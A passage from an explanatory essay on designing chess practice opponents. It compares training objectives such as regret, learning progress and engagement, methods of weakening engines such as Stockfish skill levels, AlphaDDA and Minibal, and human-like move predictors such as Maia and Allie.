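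The rule may also have the wrong baseline for games. Wilson's task has two possible answers, so a 50 per cent success rate there is no better than guessing, whereas a 50 per cent score in chess means an even match. For learning programs whose tasks end in either success or failure, the favoured target is 50 per cent. *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning* (2025) and *Actor-Curator* (2026) both derive it for language models trained by reinforcement learning. They measure how far each problem's results are likely to shift the model. The expected size of that shift is 2√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. It equals 1 at p = 0.5, about 0.71 at p = 0.85, and zero when the model always succeeds or always fails.

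85 per cent is right for one kind of learner doing one kind of task, and there is no particular reason to expect it to hold for a person playing chess. At most, the shape of the curve carries over, with little learning at either extreme.

Research on human motor skills supports the same shape but gives no number. Guadagnoli and Lee's challenge point framework, set out in *Challenge Point* (2004), distinguishes a task's inherent difficulty from its difficulty for a particular person under particular conditions. It relates learning to the information a person gets from performing. An easy task yields little information because success was certain. Harder tasks yield more, but beyond some point the person can no longer use the additional information. That point moves towards harder tasks as skill grows, and it usually lies beyond the difficulty at which the person performs best.

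The framework fits Shea and Morgan's results, but it is hard to turn into a formula because a designer would need to know how much information a trainee can use, and game scores don't measure that. *An extended challenge-based framework for practice design in sports coaching* makes the target vary more by adding the learner's motivation and how closely practice resembles competition. It also separates practice for learning from practice for competition and for maintaining existing skills, so the 1,400 player might reasonably want harder opponents in an ordinary month than in the week before a tournament.

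*Optimizing challenge through performance-contingent practice in dart-throwing* describes a good way to test whether matching difficulty to the person helps. It split 20 novices into two groups. In the first, each person's results determined how far from the board they threw. In the second, each person practised at the distances used by a partner in the first group. Both groups therefore faced the same difficulties, but only the first group's were set by their own performance. With 20 people, the study could detect only a large effect, but the same comparison would work for chess opponents.

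### Regret

An adversary rewarded only when the learner fails can easily succeed by setting impossible tasks. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) show this in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, using a program that builds mazes for a learning program to walk through. When they rewarded the builder for the learner's failures, it tended to wall off the goal, and a learner gets no useful practice from an unsolvable maze.

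Some researchers still defend using an adversarial teacher. *Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) gives the teacher an objective directly opposed to the student's, on the grounds that a student who solves everything has nothing left to learn. Ideally, the teacher then settles on tasks just beyond the student's ability. The paper concedes that this isn't guaranteed with a simple teacher.

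Dennis and colleagues changed the reward instead. Their method, PAIRED, adds another learning program, the antagonist, which attempts the same mazes as the original learner, the protagonist. The builder's reward is

regret = antagonist's score − protagonist's score

The builder gets no reward from an impossible maze, because the protagonist and antagonist both score zero, and very little from a maze that both can solve. It gets a high reward only from mazes that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If faster solutions score higher, the antagonist does best in easy mazes, so the builder gets the most reward from the easiest maze that the protagonist still fails. Once the protagonist learns to solve that maze, the builder has to find a harder one.

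In tests on unseen mazes designed by people, learners trained by PAIRED solved one called Labyrinth in 40 per cent of attempts, compared with 10 per cent for learners trained by the hostile builder and 0 for learners trained on random mazes. On a harder maze, the figures were 18, 0 and 0 per cent. Each figure comes from only 50 attempts, ten for each of five trained programs, but PAIRED's learners did best on both mazes.

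A second experiment is closer to the problem of opponent strength. The adversary pushed on the joints of a simulated hopping robot. Over 300 rounds of training, Dennis and colleagues raised its maximum force from a tenth of the robot's strength to equal strength, then removed the limit. With no limit, the hostile adversary drove the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while the PAIRED adversary kept the task possible without anyone tuning it.

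PAIRED's adversary chooses the task, and a chess program could do something similar by steering the game towards certain positions. Suppose it can reach three kinds of position, and players at different levels would score as follows against the same opponent. The numbers are invented.

| Kind of position | 1,400 player's score | 1,600 player's score | Regret against a 1,600 player | Regret against a perfect player who always wins |
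|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar endgame | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Exposed king, simple threats | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Very long calculation | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Regret measured against the 1,600 player picks out the exposed king, which the trainee can probably learn to handle, while regret measured against the perfect player picks out the long calculation. If the comparison player always wins, regret is 1 minus the trainee's score, and maximizing it means beating the trainee as often as possible. A full-strength chess engine is therefore the wrong antagonist. PAIRED avoids the problem because its antagonist learns alongside the protagonist and is never far ahead. For a human trainee, the designer would need a program that plays like a somewhat better person.

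Even for learning programs, regret has been hard to use. Its strict definition compares the learner with the best possible play, which is rarely known, so most later methods estimate regret instead. Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked two common estimates on 2,500 robot-navigation tasks and found that neither reliably picked out the tasks the learner could solve sometimes but not always. As a result, much of the training time went on tasks the learner had already mastered. They did better by estimating the learner's success rate p on each task and training on the tasks with the highest p(1 − p), which again peaks at a success rate of 50 per cent. True regret worked well in the few settings simple enough to compute it.

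Some regret also can't be removed. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) shows that once the learner has reduced its worst regret as far as it can, the adversary keeps choosing tasks where it can't reduce regret further, and learning stalls even though the learner could still improve elsewhere. *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) adds that a task with a lot of room for improvement may still be a poor one to learn from. A 1,400 player who thinks slowly would face both problems. Stronger players would always do better in positions that demand fast calculation, so a program following regret could keep choosing those positions while the trainee's openings went unpractised.

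### The trainee's measured improvement

If the aim is a better player, the obvious reward is how much better the player has become. Tutoring software has used a version of this called learning progress. Clement, Lopes and colleagues (2013), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Intelligent Tutoring Systems*, compute it for each type of exercise from the pupil's last d answers:

r = share correct in the latest d/2 answers − share correct in the d/2 answers before them

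With d = 8, if a pupil gets two of the first four exercises right and then three of the next four, r = 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25. If the pupil always succeeds or always fails, r is zero. The program keeps a running average of r for each type of exercise and offers the types with higher averages more often, while still trying the others occasionally. Rewarding learning progress therefore steers the program away from both trivial and impossible tasks, and the designer doesn't have to choose a target success rate.

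Clement and colleagues tested the method, ZPDES, with 400 children aged seven and eight from 11 schools around Bordeaux. The children practised making up sums of money for 40 minutes. One group followed a sequence designed by an expert, one used ZPDES, and one used RiARiT, a program with a more detailed model of the skills involved. A control group did not use the software. On the hardest type of exercise, giving change for two objects, the ZPDES children reached an average level of 1.05, against 0.70 with RiARiT and 0.14 with the expert's sequence. On the simplest type, the average was higher with the expert's sequence than with ZPDES, at 5.42 against 2.79.

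These levels show how far the children got during practice, which depended partly on which exercises the software offered them. The children also took tests a few days before and after. The paper reports that those who used the software improved more on these tests than those who didn't, but it doesn't compare test results for the three ways of choosing exercises. So the study is good evidence that the exercises helped, but much weaker evidence that choosing them by learning progress led to more learning. RiARiT also did better than ZPDES with simulated pupils but worse with real ones, which is a reason to be careful about tuning a training opponent on simulated trainees.

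A chess game takes far longer than an arithmetic exercise and produces only one result, so it yields much less information for the time spent. Suppose the 1,400 player makes a large improvement of 100 points. Their expected score against a fixed opponent rated 1,400 rises from 0.50 to 0.64. If the program compares the latest ten games with the ten before them, the difference has a standard error of about 0.22, so chance will often hide or reverse the gain. It takes about 200 games, 100 in each group, for the gain to be twice its standard error. For an improvement of 20 points, it takes nearly 5,000.

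Learning programs have this problem too, and their designers reduce it by using more data. *PAC* (2026), a method for training language models, fits a straight line through the average reward on each task over many past training steps, because one batch of results is too noisy. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) also uses the slope of a line fitted to at most seven observations from the preceding 12 rounds. A program can produce those results in minutes, but a person who plays three games an evening needs more than two months to play 200.

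People's results are also noisy, and more games don't fully remove the noise. Clement and colleagues mention distraction and mistakes in using the software. Two trainees can give the same answer when one knows the procedure and the other has guessed under pressure, so *PACE* (2026), a system for training emergency call-takers, keeps an estimate of each skill and updates it after every simulated call.

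Unlike a tutoring exercise, which has a fixed difficulty, an opponent can change its own strength. If its reward is the rise in the trainee's score, it can earn that reward by playing well for ten games and badly for the next ten, even if the trainee hasn't improved. The designer has to measure improvement against something the opponent doesn't control, such as a separate program with fixed settings.

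It also matters when improvement is measured. A program rewarded for improvement within the session would have chosen the blocked practice in Shea and Morgan's experiment, which led to worse retention. Rewarding improvement on a test two weeks later would solve this, but the program would then receive perhaps two rewards a month, and it would be unclear which games had led to them.

The designer can still use learning progress for smaller pieces of the game. A trainee can attempt 30 short tactical positions in an evening, and the designer can keep a separate record for each kind of tactic. This is close to what Clement and colleagues recommend, since they expect their method to suit simple exercises with many interactions.

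Some systems instead combine quick signals about the trainee with slower ones about skill. In *A Personalized and Adaptive Intelligent Tutoring System for Psychomotor Learning*, Yuh and Jain (2026) try to keep learners' confidence in line with their performance, keep their workload moderate, and move them on to higher stages of skill, weighting these aims differently for each learner. Weighted mixtures are also common in pilot training. They help with the delay, but someone has to decide how much gain in skill a gain in confidence is worth.

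### Keeping the trainee playing

Commercial games usually need players to come back, and companies can measure that within a week. Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017), in *EOMM*, written largely at the game publisher Electronic Arts, turn it into an objective for choosing who plays whom online. They define churn as playing no games within a set period, such as seven days. Their system pairs players to minimize the total

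churn risk of player A after the match + churn risk of player B after the match

It estimates each risk from the player's recent history and the likely result. In one popular game, the risk depended strongly on the last three results.

| Last three results, latest on the right | Share of players who then stopped for seven days |
|---|---|
| Loss, loss, win | 2.6–2.7% |
| Win, win, win | 3.7% |
| Loss, win, loss | 4.6–4.7% |
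| Win, win, loss | 4.9% |
| Loss, loss, loss | 5.1% |

Chen and colleagues show that pairing equally skilled players minimizes churn only under a special condition, although many matchmaking systems assume that players prefer even games. Suppose that a player's risk of quitting depends only on their latest result. The expected number of players who quit after a draw is then twice the risk after a draw, and after a decisive game it is the risk after a win plus the risk after a loss. Pairing equals makes draws as likely as possible, so it is the best policy if decisive games lose more players than draws and the worst if they lose fewer. When earlier results also matter, the best match varies from player to player. In simulations based on a game company's data, matching to minimize churn kept more players than matching by skill.

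A training opponent that minimized the trainee's risk of quitting after each game would let the 1,400 player win every time. In a match between two people, one player's win is usually the other's loss, which limits how many wins the system can hand out. A computer opponent doesn't quit, so only the trainee's risk counts. For every pair of earlier results where Chen and colleagues list both outcomes, players were less likely to stop after a win than after a loss. These figures are correlations, and players who lose three times running may differ from those who don't, but a program optimizing on this data would still act on them.

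A trainee who always wins gets no practice responding to good moves. Chen and colleagues did not measure learning, and had no reason to. They point out that a company could use the same framework to maximize time in the game "or even spending". Soderstrom and Bjork's finding that learners often prefer the less effective method of practice suggests that the gap between enjoyment and learning isn't limited to extreme cases. The gap also appears in sports coaching, where *Appropriate failure to create effective learning* attributes many poor competition results to preparation that unintentionally aimed at immediate success.

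Yet a trainee who stops playing stops learning from the opponent, so a designer can't ignore churn. If the risk of a break of a week or more stayed at 5.1 per cent after every game, a player would play about 20 games on average before taking one. At 2.7 per cent the average would be about 37, so the tougher opponent would have to teach nearly twice as much per game to compensate. It seems better to treat engagement as a constraint, for example by making the opponent easier after three straight losses, and to use something else as the objective.

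### Applying the six objectives to the 1,400 player

A reasonable starting point for the 1,400 player is to keep their score near half, since even games give the most information per result and leave room for error in both directions. The designer can use regret or learning progress to choose which positions to practise, and can measure improvement once a month against a program that never changes. Half is a judgement, because none of the studies of people covered here compared different win rates in a game like chess.

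| Objective | Opponent it leads to for the 1,400 player | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | An engine at full strength, against which the player will almost certainly lose every game | Results stop showing whether the player has improved |
| Winning a set share, with λ = 0.75 | A program rated about 1,590, which gives up 5 points in 20 games | The program can lose in ways that teach nothing, and a low λ can lead to stagnation |
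| An 85 per cent success rate | A program rated about 1,100 if the target applies to games, or positions the player solves 85 per cent of the time if it applies to decisions | The rule describes two-way choices by learners that use gradient descent |
| Regret | A program that steers towards positions where a 1,600 player would do much better | It needs a good model of the 1,600 player, and can get stuck on gaps the trainee can't close |
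| Measured improvement | Whichever opponent came before the largest gains against a fixed test program | It takes about 200 games to detect a gain of 100 points |
| Engagement | A program that lets the player win, especially after losses | The player keeps coming back without getting better |

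## Making a strong program play more weakly

A designer who wants a player rated 1,400 to score about half the points usually starts with a program that would win every game. Most ways of weakening the program can achieve that score, but each produces its own kind of mistake, and the trainee spends months practising against those mistakes. Random blunders are the easiest to program and probably the least useful. A better simple option is to shorten the program's search and make it skip the kinds of move that weaker players miss.

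Two newer algorithms, AlphaDDA and Minibal, keep the score nearly equal without needing a rating for the trainee, partly by giving back advantages. Their inventors tested them only against other programs, so there is no evidence yet that people learn from them.

### Random errors at a fixed rate

The simplest weakened program plays its best move most of the time and a random legal move otherwise. If one move in ten is random, a 40-move game contains about four of them, and the chance of at least one in the first ten moves is 65 per cent (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A trainee can do well by keeping everything defended and waiting for a bad random move.

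A gentler version adds a random bonus to each move's score and plays the highest-scoring move. When Madsen asked other chess programmers about a similar method in *Score Inaccuracy*, they disagreed about the result. Ed Schröder's engine had a "Club Player" option that added between zero and two pawns to each move's score, and he reported that it blundered two or three times a game, like an average player. Robert Hyatt, who wrote the engine Crafty, objected that such a program plays several moves like a grandmaster and then one like a patzer (a weak player), and that people don't play that way. Uri Blass, whose rating was near 2,000, partly agreed. He said most of his own moves were grandmaster-level, but a search one move deep would rarely expose his bad ones.

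Blass's point is the useful one for a designer because it attributes the difference to the kind of mistake. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Playing Strength* records a related observation by Tord Romstad, that practical strength depends mainly on a player's worst moves. A few random moves can therefore lower a superhuman program's playing strength to 1,400, even though its other 36 moves are far above that level.

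### Shorter search

Limiting a program's search speed can also bring it to a target rating. In the discussion that Madsen started, Alexander Schmidt described a limit that doubled the positions an engine could examine per second for every 65 rating points. For the engine SlowChess, the limit was about 150 positions a second at 1,500 and 313,000 at 2,500. Schmidt then played SlowChess against dedicated chess computers of matching rating, mostly Mephisto models. It scored between 45 and 58 per cent in eight matches, seven of which were 50 games long.

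A program limited to a short search typically plays nearly perfectly within that search and misses whatever lies beyond it. A player rated 1,400 would never win a piece from it with a simple threat, but could win repeatedly with a trap one move longer than the search. Very short searches also fail at things a club player can do. In the discussion of Madsen's *MadChess UCI_LimitStrength Algorithm*, another programmer reported that an engine of moderate strength struggled to checkmate a lone king with a king and rook. The remedies were special rules for such endings or a slightly deeper search in them.

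Depth settings are also less exact than they look. Engines count depth in half-moves (one move by one side), but Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a reported depth as only a guide, because the program drops unpromising branches and can miss moves that a full search would find.

### Noise in the evaluation

A program that scores positions at random still doesn't play at random if it searches ahead. Suppose each final position in the search gets a random number between 0 and 1. If the program can choose among five of these positions, the best score averages 5/6, or 0.83, and with thirty it averages 30/31, or 0.97. The search therefore favours moves that give the program many options and its opponent few, and these are often decent chess moves.

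This limits how weak the method can make a program, though programmers disagree about the limit. In the thread *Questions for the Stockfish team*, one contributor could not get an engine's rating below about 1,800 with a purely random evaluation, while the program in Daniel Shawul's test did not come close to reaching 1,000. The limit seems to depend on how the programmer adds the noise.

A contributor pointed out to Madsen that a small evaluation error, such as a fifth of a pawn, weakens a program's positional judgement but leaves its tactics almost intact. A player rated 1,600 makes both positional and tactical mistakes. To avoid creating a "positional idiot / tactical genius", Hyatt slowed the search as well as adding noise.

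### Skipping moves

Pawel Koziol took a different approach in the engine Rodent, also described in the thread begun by Madsen. The program considers all its own immediate moves but randomly leaves some later moves out of its search, as a person might overlook a reply. Rules stop it from overlooking the obvious:

- Above a setting of 999, it always considers capturing the piece that has just moved.
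- Above 1,199, it always considers captures by pawns.
- Above 1,399, it always considers promoting a pawn to a queen.
- Above 1,499, it always considers every way out of check.

At higher settings, the gaps also occur further ahead in the search, so a mistake can usually be explained by a particular reply the program missed. Koziol had tuned the method at only two levels, around 2,000 and 2,200. He found that at weaker levels the rating also depended on style, and that attacking and defensive versions outperformed balanced ones. A designer would have to calibrate each style separately.

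Madsen's engine MadChess applies a similar principle to the final choice of move. It excludes moves that even a novice wouldn't play, according to *MadChess 3.2 Released*. In *Engines with limited strength*, Madsen, a novice with an online rating of about 1,000, reported that the weakened engine was fun and fairly consistent to play against, though this is one player's opinion of their own program.

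### The strength settings in Stockfish

Stockfish has two settings for weaker play. Skill Level runs from 0 to 20, and UCI_Elo accepts a target rating from 1,320 to 3,190, according to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*. The program converts the rating to a skill level, so both work in the same way:

1. Stockfish searches to a depth of 1 plus the whole part of the skill level. A request for 1,400 converts to a level of about 0.6, so the depth is 1.
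2. It takes at least four of the best moves as candidates.
3. It adds a bonus to each candidate's score and plays the move with the highest total.

The code quoted by amchess (2023), in *Stockfish randomicity*, calculates the bonus as

bonus = (w × gap + d × r) / 128

Here gap is the best score minus the move's score, and w is the weakness, 120 − 2 × level. This formula for w is the one in rshogi-core, a port of the code to Japanese chess. The spread d is the difference between the best and worst candidates' scores, capped at one pawn, and r is a random whole number from 0 to w − 1.

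At level 0, the first part of the bonus cancels 120/128, or 94 per cent, of the gap between a move's score and the best move's. A move four pawns worse than the best therefore starts only a quarter of a pawn behind, and the random part can add up to 0.93 pawns to either move's score. The 1,400 player would often see the program give up a piece for nothing. At level 19, the first part cancels only 64 per cent of the gap, so the program no longer makes large errors.

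The rating a program is set to play at is a rough guide too. Stockfish's developers calibrated its ratings in games with two minutes per player plus one second per move, and anchored them to a rating list for computer programs, so they may not match ratings at the trainee's club. In *skill levels of engines Stockfish, Igel, Phalanx, Crafty*, a discussion begun by Chesskobra, JoAnn Peeler found that the UCI_Elo setting seemed far off in both engines they had tested. The designer should set the level from the trainee's own results.

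The bottom of the range is the strength of Skill Level 0, according to a reply in *Why is UCI_Elo's min 1350?*. Lichess goes lower by using Fairy-Stockfish, a related engine that allows negative skill levels. In a game discussed in *How does stockfish level 2 work in lichess?*, the level 2 Lichess opponent played Rh3 when Rh8 was checkmate. Its skill level was −5, so w would be 130 if Fairy-Stockfish uses the same formula. The bonus would then be bigger than the gap, so the engine would favor worse moves and always pass over a mate in one.

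Weakened modes also have fewer users and probably get less testing. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) records a fix for a bug that could crash Stockfish or make it return an illegal move. The bug occurred only in certain endgames when Stockfish was playing at limited strength.

### Outcome-sensitive action selection

The methods described so far weaken the program by the same amount whether it is winning or losing. Outcome-sensitive action selection adjusts to the predicted result. The program runs a tree search as usual, estimates the result of each available move, and plays the move whose estimate is nearest a target, such as an even chance of winning. The *Explorers vs Owls* study used this rule to adjust difficulty.

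*AlphaDDA* (Fujita, 2021) describes a similar method by Pratama and Krisnadhi, in which the enemy in a turn-based role-playing game looks for the action that would win or lose by the smallest margin.

The rule's main fault is that it spares trainees the consequences of their mistakes. If the 1,400 player leaves their queen undefended, the program's chance of winning might jump from 0.5 to 0.95. Taking the queen would keep it there, so the program plays something else. The trainee learns that the queen was undefended only if a review after the game points it out.

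### AlphaDDA

AlphaDDA applies dynamic difficulty adjustment to AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for board games. AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search, which estimates the value of moves by running many simulations of how the game might continue. The most successful version in Fujita's tests changes the number of simulations:

1. The network scores the position from −1, a certain loss for the program, to +1, a certain win.
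2. The program averages its last few scores.
3. It runs 10^(−A × (average + B)) simulations, rounded up and limited to a maximum.
4. It plays the move that the search then favours.

For Connect4, Fujita set A to 2, B to −1.4 and the maximum number of simulations to 200. The formula gives 10^2.8, or 631, for an even position, so the program runs the full 200. An average of 0.5 gives 64 simulations and 0.9 gives 10. But Fujita found that AlphaZero's Connect4 rating hardly rose beyond 40 simulations. The formula drops to 40 only when the average reaches 0.6, an expected score of 0.8 for the program, so a trainee would already be well behind before the opponent became noticeably weaker.

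Each pairing played 100 games. In Connect4, AlphaDDA drew 96 games against full-strength AlphaZero. It won 46 and lost 54 against a plain Monte Carlo program with 100 simulations, and won 69 and lost 30 against a minimax program. It won 98 games against a player that moved at random, because it was too strong even with one simulation. Fujita chose the settings by testing them against five programs, including these four. Results against programs left out of that tuning were mixed. One minimax program lost 68 games to AlphaDDA in Connect4 but 96 in Othello on a small board. Fujita also used a generous standard for success, counting a Connect4 result of 22 wins and 76 losses as adjusting to the opponent.

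Fujita tried two other versions. One switched off random parts of the network when the program was ahead, and it did nearly as well. The other changed the search to prefer worse moves when the program was winning, and it lost almost every Connect4 game except those against the random player. It avoided winning for so long that it reached endgames that were already lost.

### Minibal

*Minibal* (Cohen-Solal and Cazenave, 2026) addresses the same problem with algorithms that keep a strong program's evaluation function and change only the rule for choosing moves. The search works like ordinary minimax on the opponent's turns. On the program's own turns, the first version picks the move whose value is nearest zero, which is outcome-sensitive selection with an even result as the target.

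The second version, Minibal₊, ignores losing moves as long as it has an alternative:

1. If any moves have a value of zero or more, it plays the one with the smallest value.
2. Otherwise, it plays the move that loses by the least.

The value measures the margin of victory, which in chess is the difference in the pieces left at the end. The program never estimates the trainee's skill. The stated aim is a narrow win, but the formula allows a margin of zero and so ranks a certain draw above a narrow win.

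Cohen-Solal and Cazenave tested the algorithms on seven board games, including chess. For each game, they trained 40 evaluation functions and had the 20 strongest play the 20 weakest, which they weakened further by using versions from earlier in training. The table shows the stronger side's results with 20 seconds per move.

| Rule for choosing moves | Won | Drew | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary search for a win | 95% | 3% | 2% |
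| Value nearest zero | 1% | 30% | 69% |
| Minibal₊ | 21% | 54% | 24% |

The rule that aims at the middle loses most of its games, usually by a small margin. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave suspect that it chooses slightly losing positions too often, which gives weak opponents many chances to win. Minibal₊ gave its opponents about 51 per cent of the points.

Against a much weaker program, Minibal₊'s wins exceeded its losses by 38 percentage points. Cutting its thinking time from 20 seconds to one second per move reduced the difference to 2 points. A chess player rated 1,400 is also much weaker than a superhuman engine, so a designer would probably have to tune the engine's thinking time as well.

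Minibal₊ can also pass up a certain win for a position it scores as only slightly winning, which a trainee might find insulting. Making it always take a proven win fixes this and changes the difference between wins and losses from −3 to +10 points. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave argue that close games are more engaging and better for learning, but no people took part in their tests, and they say they lack the resources for a proper study with human players. Like Fujita's, their results concern performance during practice, showing that a program can keep a game close.

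### One position worked by hand

Suppose the program is in check and has only three legal moves. The numbers are invented, and for simplicity there are no draws. The value is twice the chance of winning, minus 1, so it runs from −1 to +1.

| Move | Program's chance of winning | Value | Score in pawns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | +0.70 | +3.0 |
| B | 0.60 | +0.20 | +0.7 |
| C | 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.3 |

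A win-maximizing opponent plays A. The other methods choose as follows.

| Method | Move | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Random move one time in ten | A 93%, B 3%, C 3% | The random move is itself A a third of the time |
| Shorter search | B, if A's advantage lies beyond the search | Without its winning combination, A might look like 0.50 |
| Random bonus of up to two pawns | A | No bonus can close a gap of 2.3 pawns |
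| Stockfish at Skill Level 0 | A 52%, B 28%, C 20% | After the fixed part of the bonus, the scores are 3.00, 2.86 and 2.79 |
| Outcome-sensitive, target 0.5 | C | 0.45 is nearer to 0.5 than 0.60 is |
| AlphaDDA, Connect4 settings | Probably A | An average value of 0.70 gives 26 simulations, usually enough to find it |
| Minibal₊ | B | It has the smallest value that isn't negative |

The Stockfish row is calculated as if its one-move search had produced these scores. Stockfish would play C, the worst move, about one time in five, by chance rather than because of anything the trainee did. Outcome-sensitive selection always plays C here, but it would play A if A were closest to an even game.

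### Deliberate mistakes in commercial games

Video game designers program opponents to make mistakes, mainly so that players feel they lost fairly. A computer-controlled enemy can aim and fire almost instantly, while a person needs about a quarter of a second just to react to something they see, so designers add a delay. Zhao, Borovikov and colleagues at Electronic Arts warn in *Winning Isn't Everything* (2019) that players may find an opponent with unreasonably fast reactions unfair rather than challenging. An opponent that is too easy may suit novices but loses their interest after a handful of matches.

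Zhao and colleagues separate skill, how efficiently a program does its task, from style, which they define loosely as how a player engages with the game. A program can have the right win rate and still have the wrong style if it relies on memory, computing power or reactions that no person has. They give their programs only information that a human player could have. They can't measure players' engagement before a game's release, so designers play against the programs and judge the experience. Their advice is therefore professional judgement about enjoyment, and they did not measure learning.

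A missed first shot can warn the player of an attack. Paul Hellquist, a designer of the shooter *BioShock* (2007), has said that enemies' first shots always missed, so that damage never came without warning. Other games warn the player with a shout before a grenade, a visible laser sight, or an arm drawn back before a blow.

In training, it also matters whether the trainee will meet each of these aids outside the game. Boxers shift their weight before a punch, so a program that exaggerates this movement can teach beginners where to look. A real enemy has no reason to miss the first shot, and a trainee who gets used to that warning may wait for one. A designer can start with the artificial aids and phase them out, but keep a reaction delay if it matches human reaction times.

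### Why a blunder needs a reason

Suppose a player rated 1,400 attacks the program's king, and the program moves a bishop to defend it, leaving a knight unprotected. The player takes the knight. The attack gave the bishop two pieces to defend, and the player can try to create the same problem in other games. If the program had left the knight unprotected at random, the player would have won the same piece, but their moves wouldn't have contributed to the mistake.

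A random blunder can still teach the player to check for undefended pieces. That habit matters at a rating of 1,400, and Gaessler and Piezunka's results suggest machines may not train it well. But the player could also learn it from blunders that have causes. Random blunders also make the game's result misleading, because a player with a bad plan may win anyway and conclude that the plan worked.

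This argument is based on how games work. None of these programmers compared the two kinds of blunder using human trainees, and Epstein's experiments with noisy trainers used learning programs. Still, a designer can check a weakened opponent with little effort by going through twenty of its mistakes with a chess coach and asking what a person making each one might have been looking at. If the coach can't answer for most of them, the designer can raise the search depth, restrict which moves the program may skip, or turn to programs trained on human games.

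## Building an opponent that plays like a person

Online chess sites have recorded hundreds of millions of games, including every mistake the players made. A program trained on these games can play the move that a person of a given rating would probably choose, instead of the best move. The most accurate program picks the same move as the human player 57 per cent of the time. Another played against people of all levels, and its strength was on average within about 50 rating points of theirs.

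These programs look like the best practice opponents so far for a player rated 1,400, because their mistakes resemble the ones that player will meet at the club. This judgement is based on the games they play, as there seems to be no trial of whether people improve more against them than against an ordinary weakened engine.

### Training on human moves

The program is a neural network that takes a position and gives each legal move a probability. Training raises the probability of the move the person played in the recorded game. The usual penalty for each position is −log(probability of that move).

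Suppose 100 players rated about 1,400 have reached the same position, with a knight under attack. The numbers are invented.

| Move | Players who chose it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Defend the knight | 45 | Keeps the knight |
| Take a pawn | 30 | Loses the knight |
| Attack the queen | 25 | Loses the knight |

If a position occurs 100 times in the training games, people might play the good move 45 times and two weaker moves 30 and 25 times. Each time, the network's penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave the move played. A network that gives the moves probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 has an average penalty of 1.07, compared with 1.10 for equal probabilities. A network that gives the good move 0.90 and the others 0.05 each has an average penalty of 1.70, so training pushes it away from strong play and towards what people did. Few positions after the opening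 occur 100 times, so the network has to generalize from similar ones.

The designer still has to decide how the program turns probabilities into a move. If it always plays the most likely move, it never loses the knight, although 55 of the 100 players did. If it picks a move at random according to the probabilities, it loses the knight 55 per cent of the time.

Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues explain in *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* that their program plays above the level of the people it learned from. They compare it to a committee of players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out.

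### Maia

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, built Maia from chess games on Lichess. They trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating range from 1,100 to 1,900, on 12 million games each. They tested on 10,000 games from each range, leaving out each side's first five moves and any move made with under 30 seconds on the clock, and counted how often each program chose the move the person had played.

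They ran the same test on Stockfish, limited to various search depths, and on Leela, an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero, at various stages of its training.

| Program | Highest share of moves matched | Rating of the players it matched best |
|---|---|---|
| Maia trained on 1,100-rated players | 50.8% | 1,200 |
| Maia trained on 1,500-rated players | 52.2% | 1,700 |
| Maia trained on 1,900-rated players | 52.9% | 1,900 |
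| Leela, strong version | 46.0% | 1,900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1,900 |
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1,900 |

Shortening Stockfish's search made it weaker without making it play more like weaker people. Even at depth 1, every version matched the moves of strong players more often than those of weak players. Stockfish uses depth 1 when set to a rating of 1,400, although McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg did not test the random bonus that this setting adds.

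The Maia models trained on 1,100-rated and 1,900-rated players chose the same move in 65 per cent of positions. By the Elo formula, a 1,900 player should score 99 per cent against an 1,100 player, so the whole gap in strength comes from the other third or so of positions. An engine that spreads random errors evenly over a game will make many of them in positions where even an 1,100 player would play well.

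McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also found that adding a small tree search made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points worse.

### The newer programs

With nine separate networks, a trainee who improves from 1,450 to 1,550 has to switch abruptly between opponents. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced the nine networks with one that takes both players' ratings, grouped into 11 bands, as input. In the reported tests, it predicted moves better than the 1,100 and 1,900 Maias for almost every combination of ratings.

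Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, removed the bands as well. Their program, Allie, learned from 91 million fast games. It represents a rating as a blend of two learned settings, one for a player rated 500 and one for a player rated 3,000. The weak setting's share of the blend is

(3,000 − rating) / 2,500

This is 0.64 for the 1,400 player and 0.62 for a 1,450 player, so a designer can raise the opponent's level a few points at a time.

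The newest Maia, Maia-3, uses the same kind of blend. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained it on Lichess games from January 2023 to July 2025, sampled so that every skill level counted equally. They compared it with the earlier programs on 884,049 positions from fast games played in 2022.

| Program | Share of human moves matched |
|---|---|
| Original Maia, using the network nearest the player's rating | 51.6% |
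| Maia-2 | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5, a general language model | 53.7% |
| Allie without search | 55.7% |
| Allie with search | 55.9% |
| Maia-3 | 57.1% |

GPT-3.5, which was not designed for chess, predicted moves better than the first two Maias in this comparison. This may be partly because its input included the moves played so far, while these versions of Maia received only the current position. Monroe and colleagues found that giving Maia-3 the previous seven positions improved its predictions substantially. No program could reach 100 per cent accuracy, because people with the same rating play different moves. In the knight example, the best possible guess is right 45 per cent of the time.

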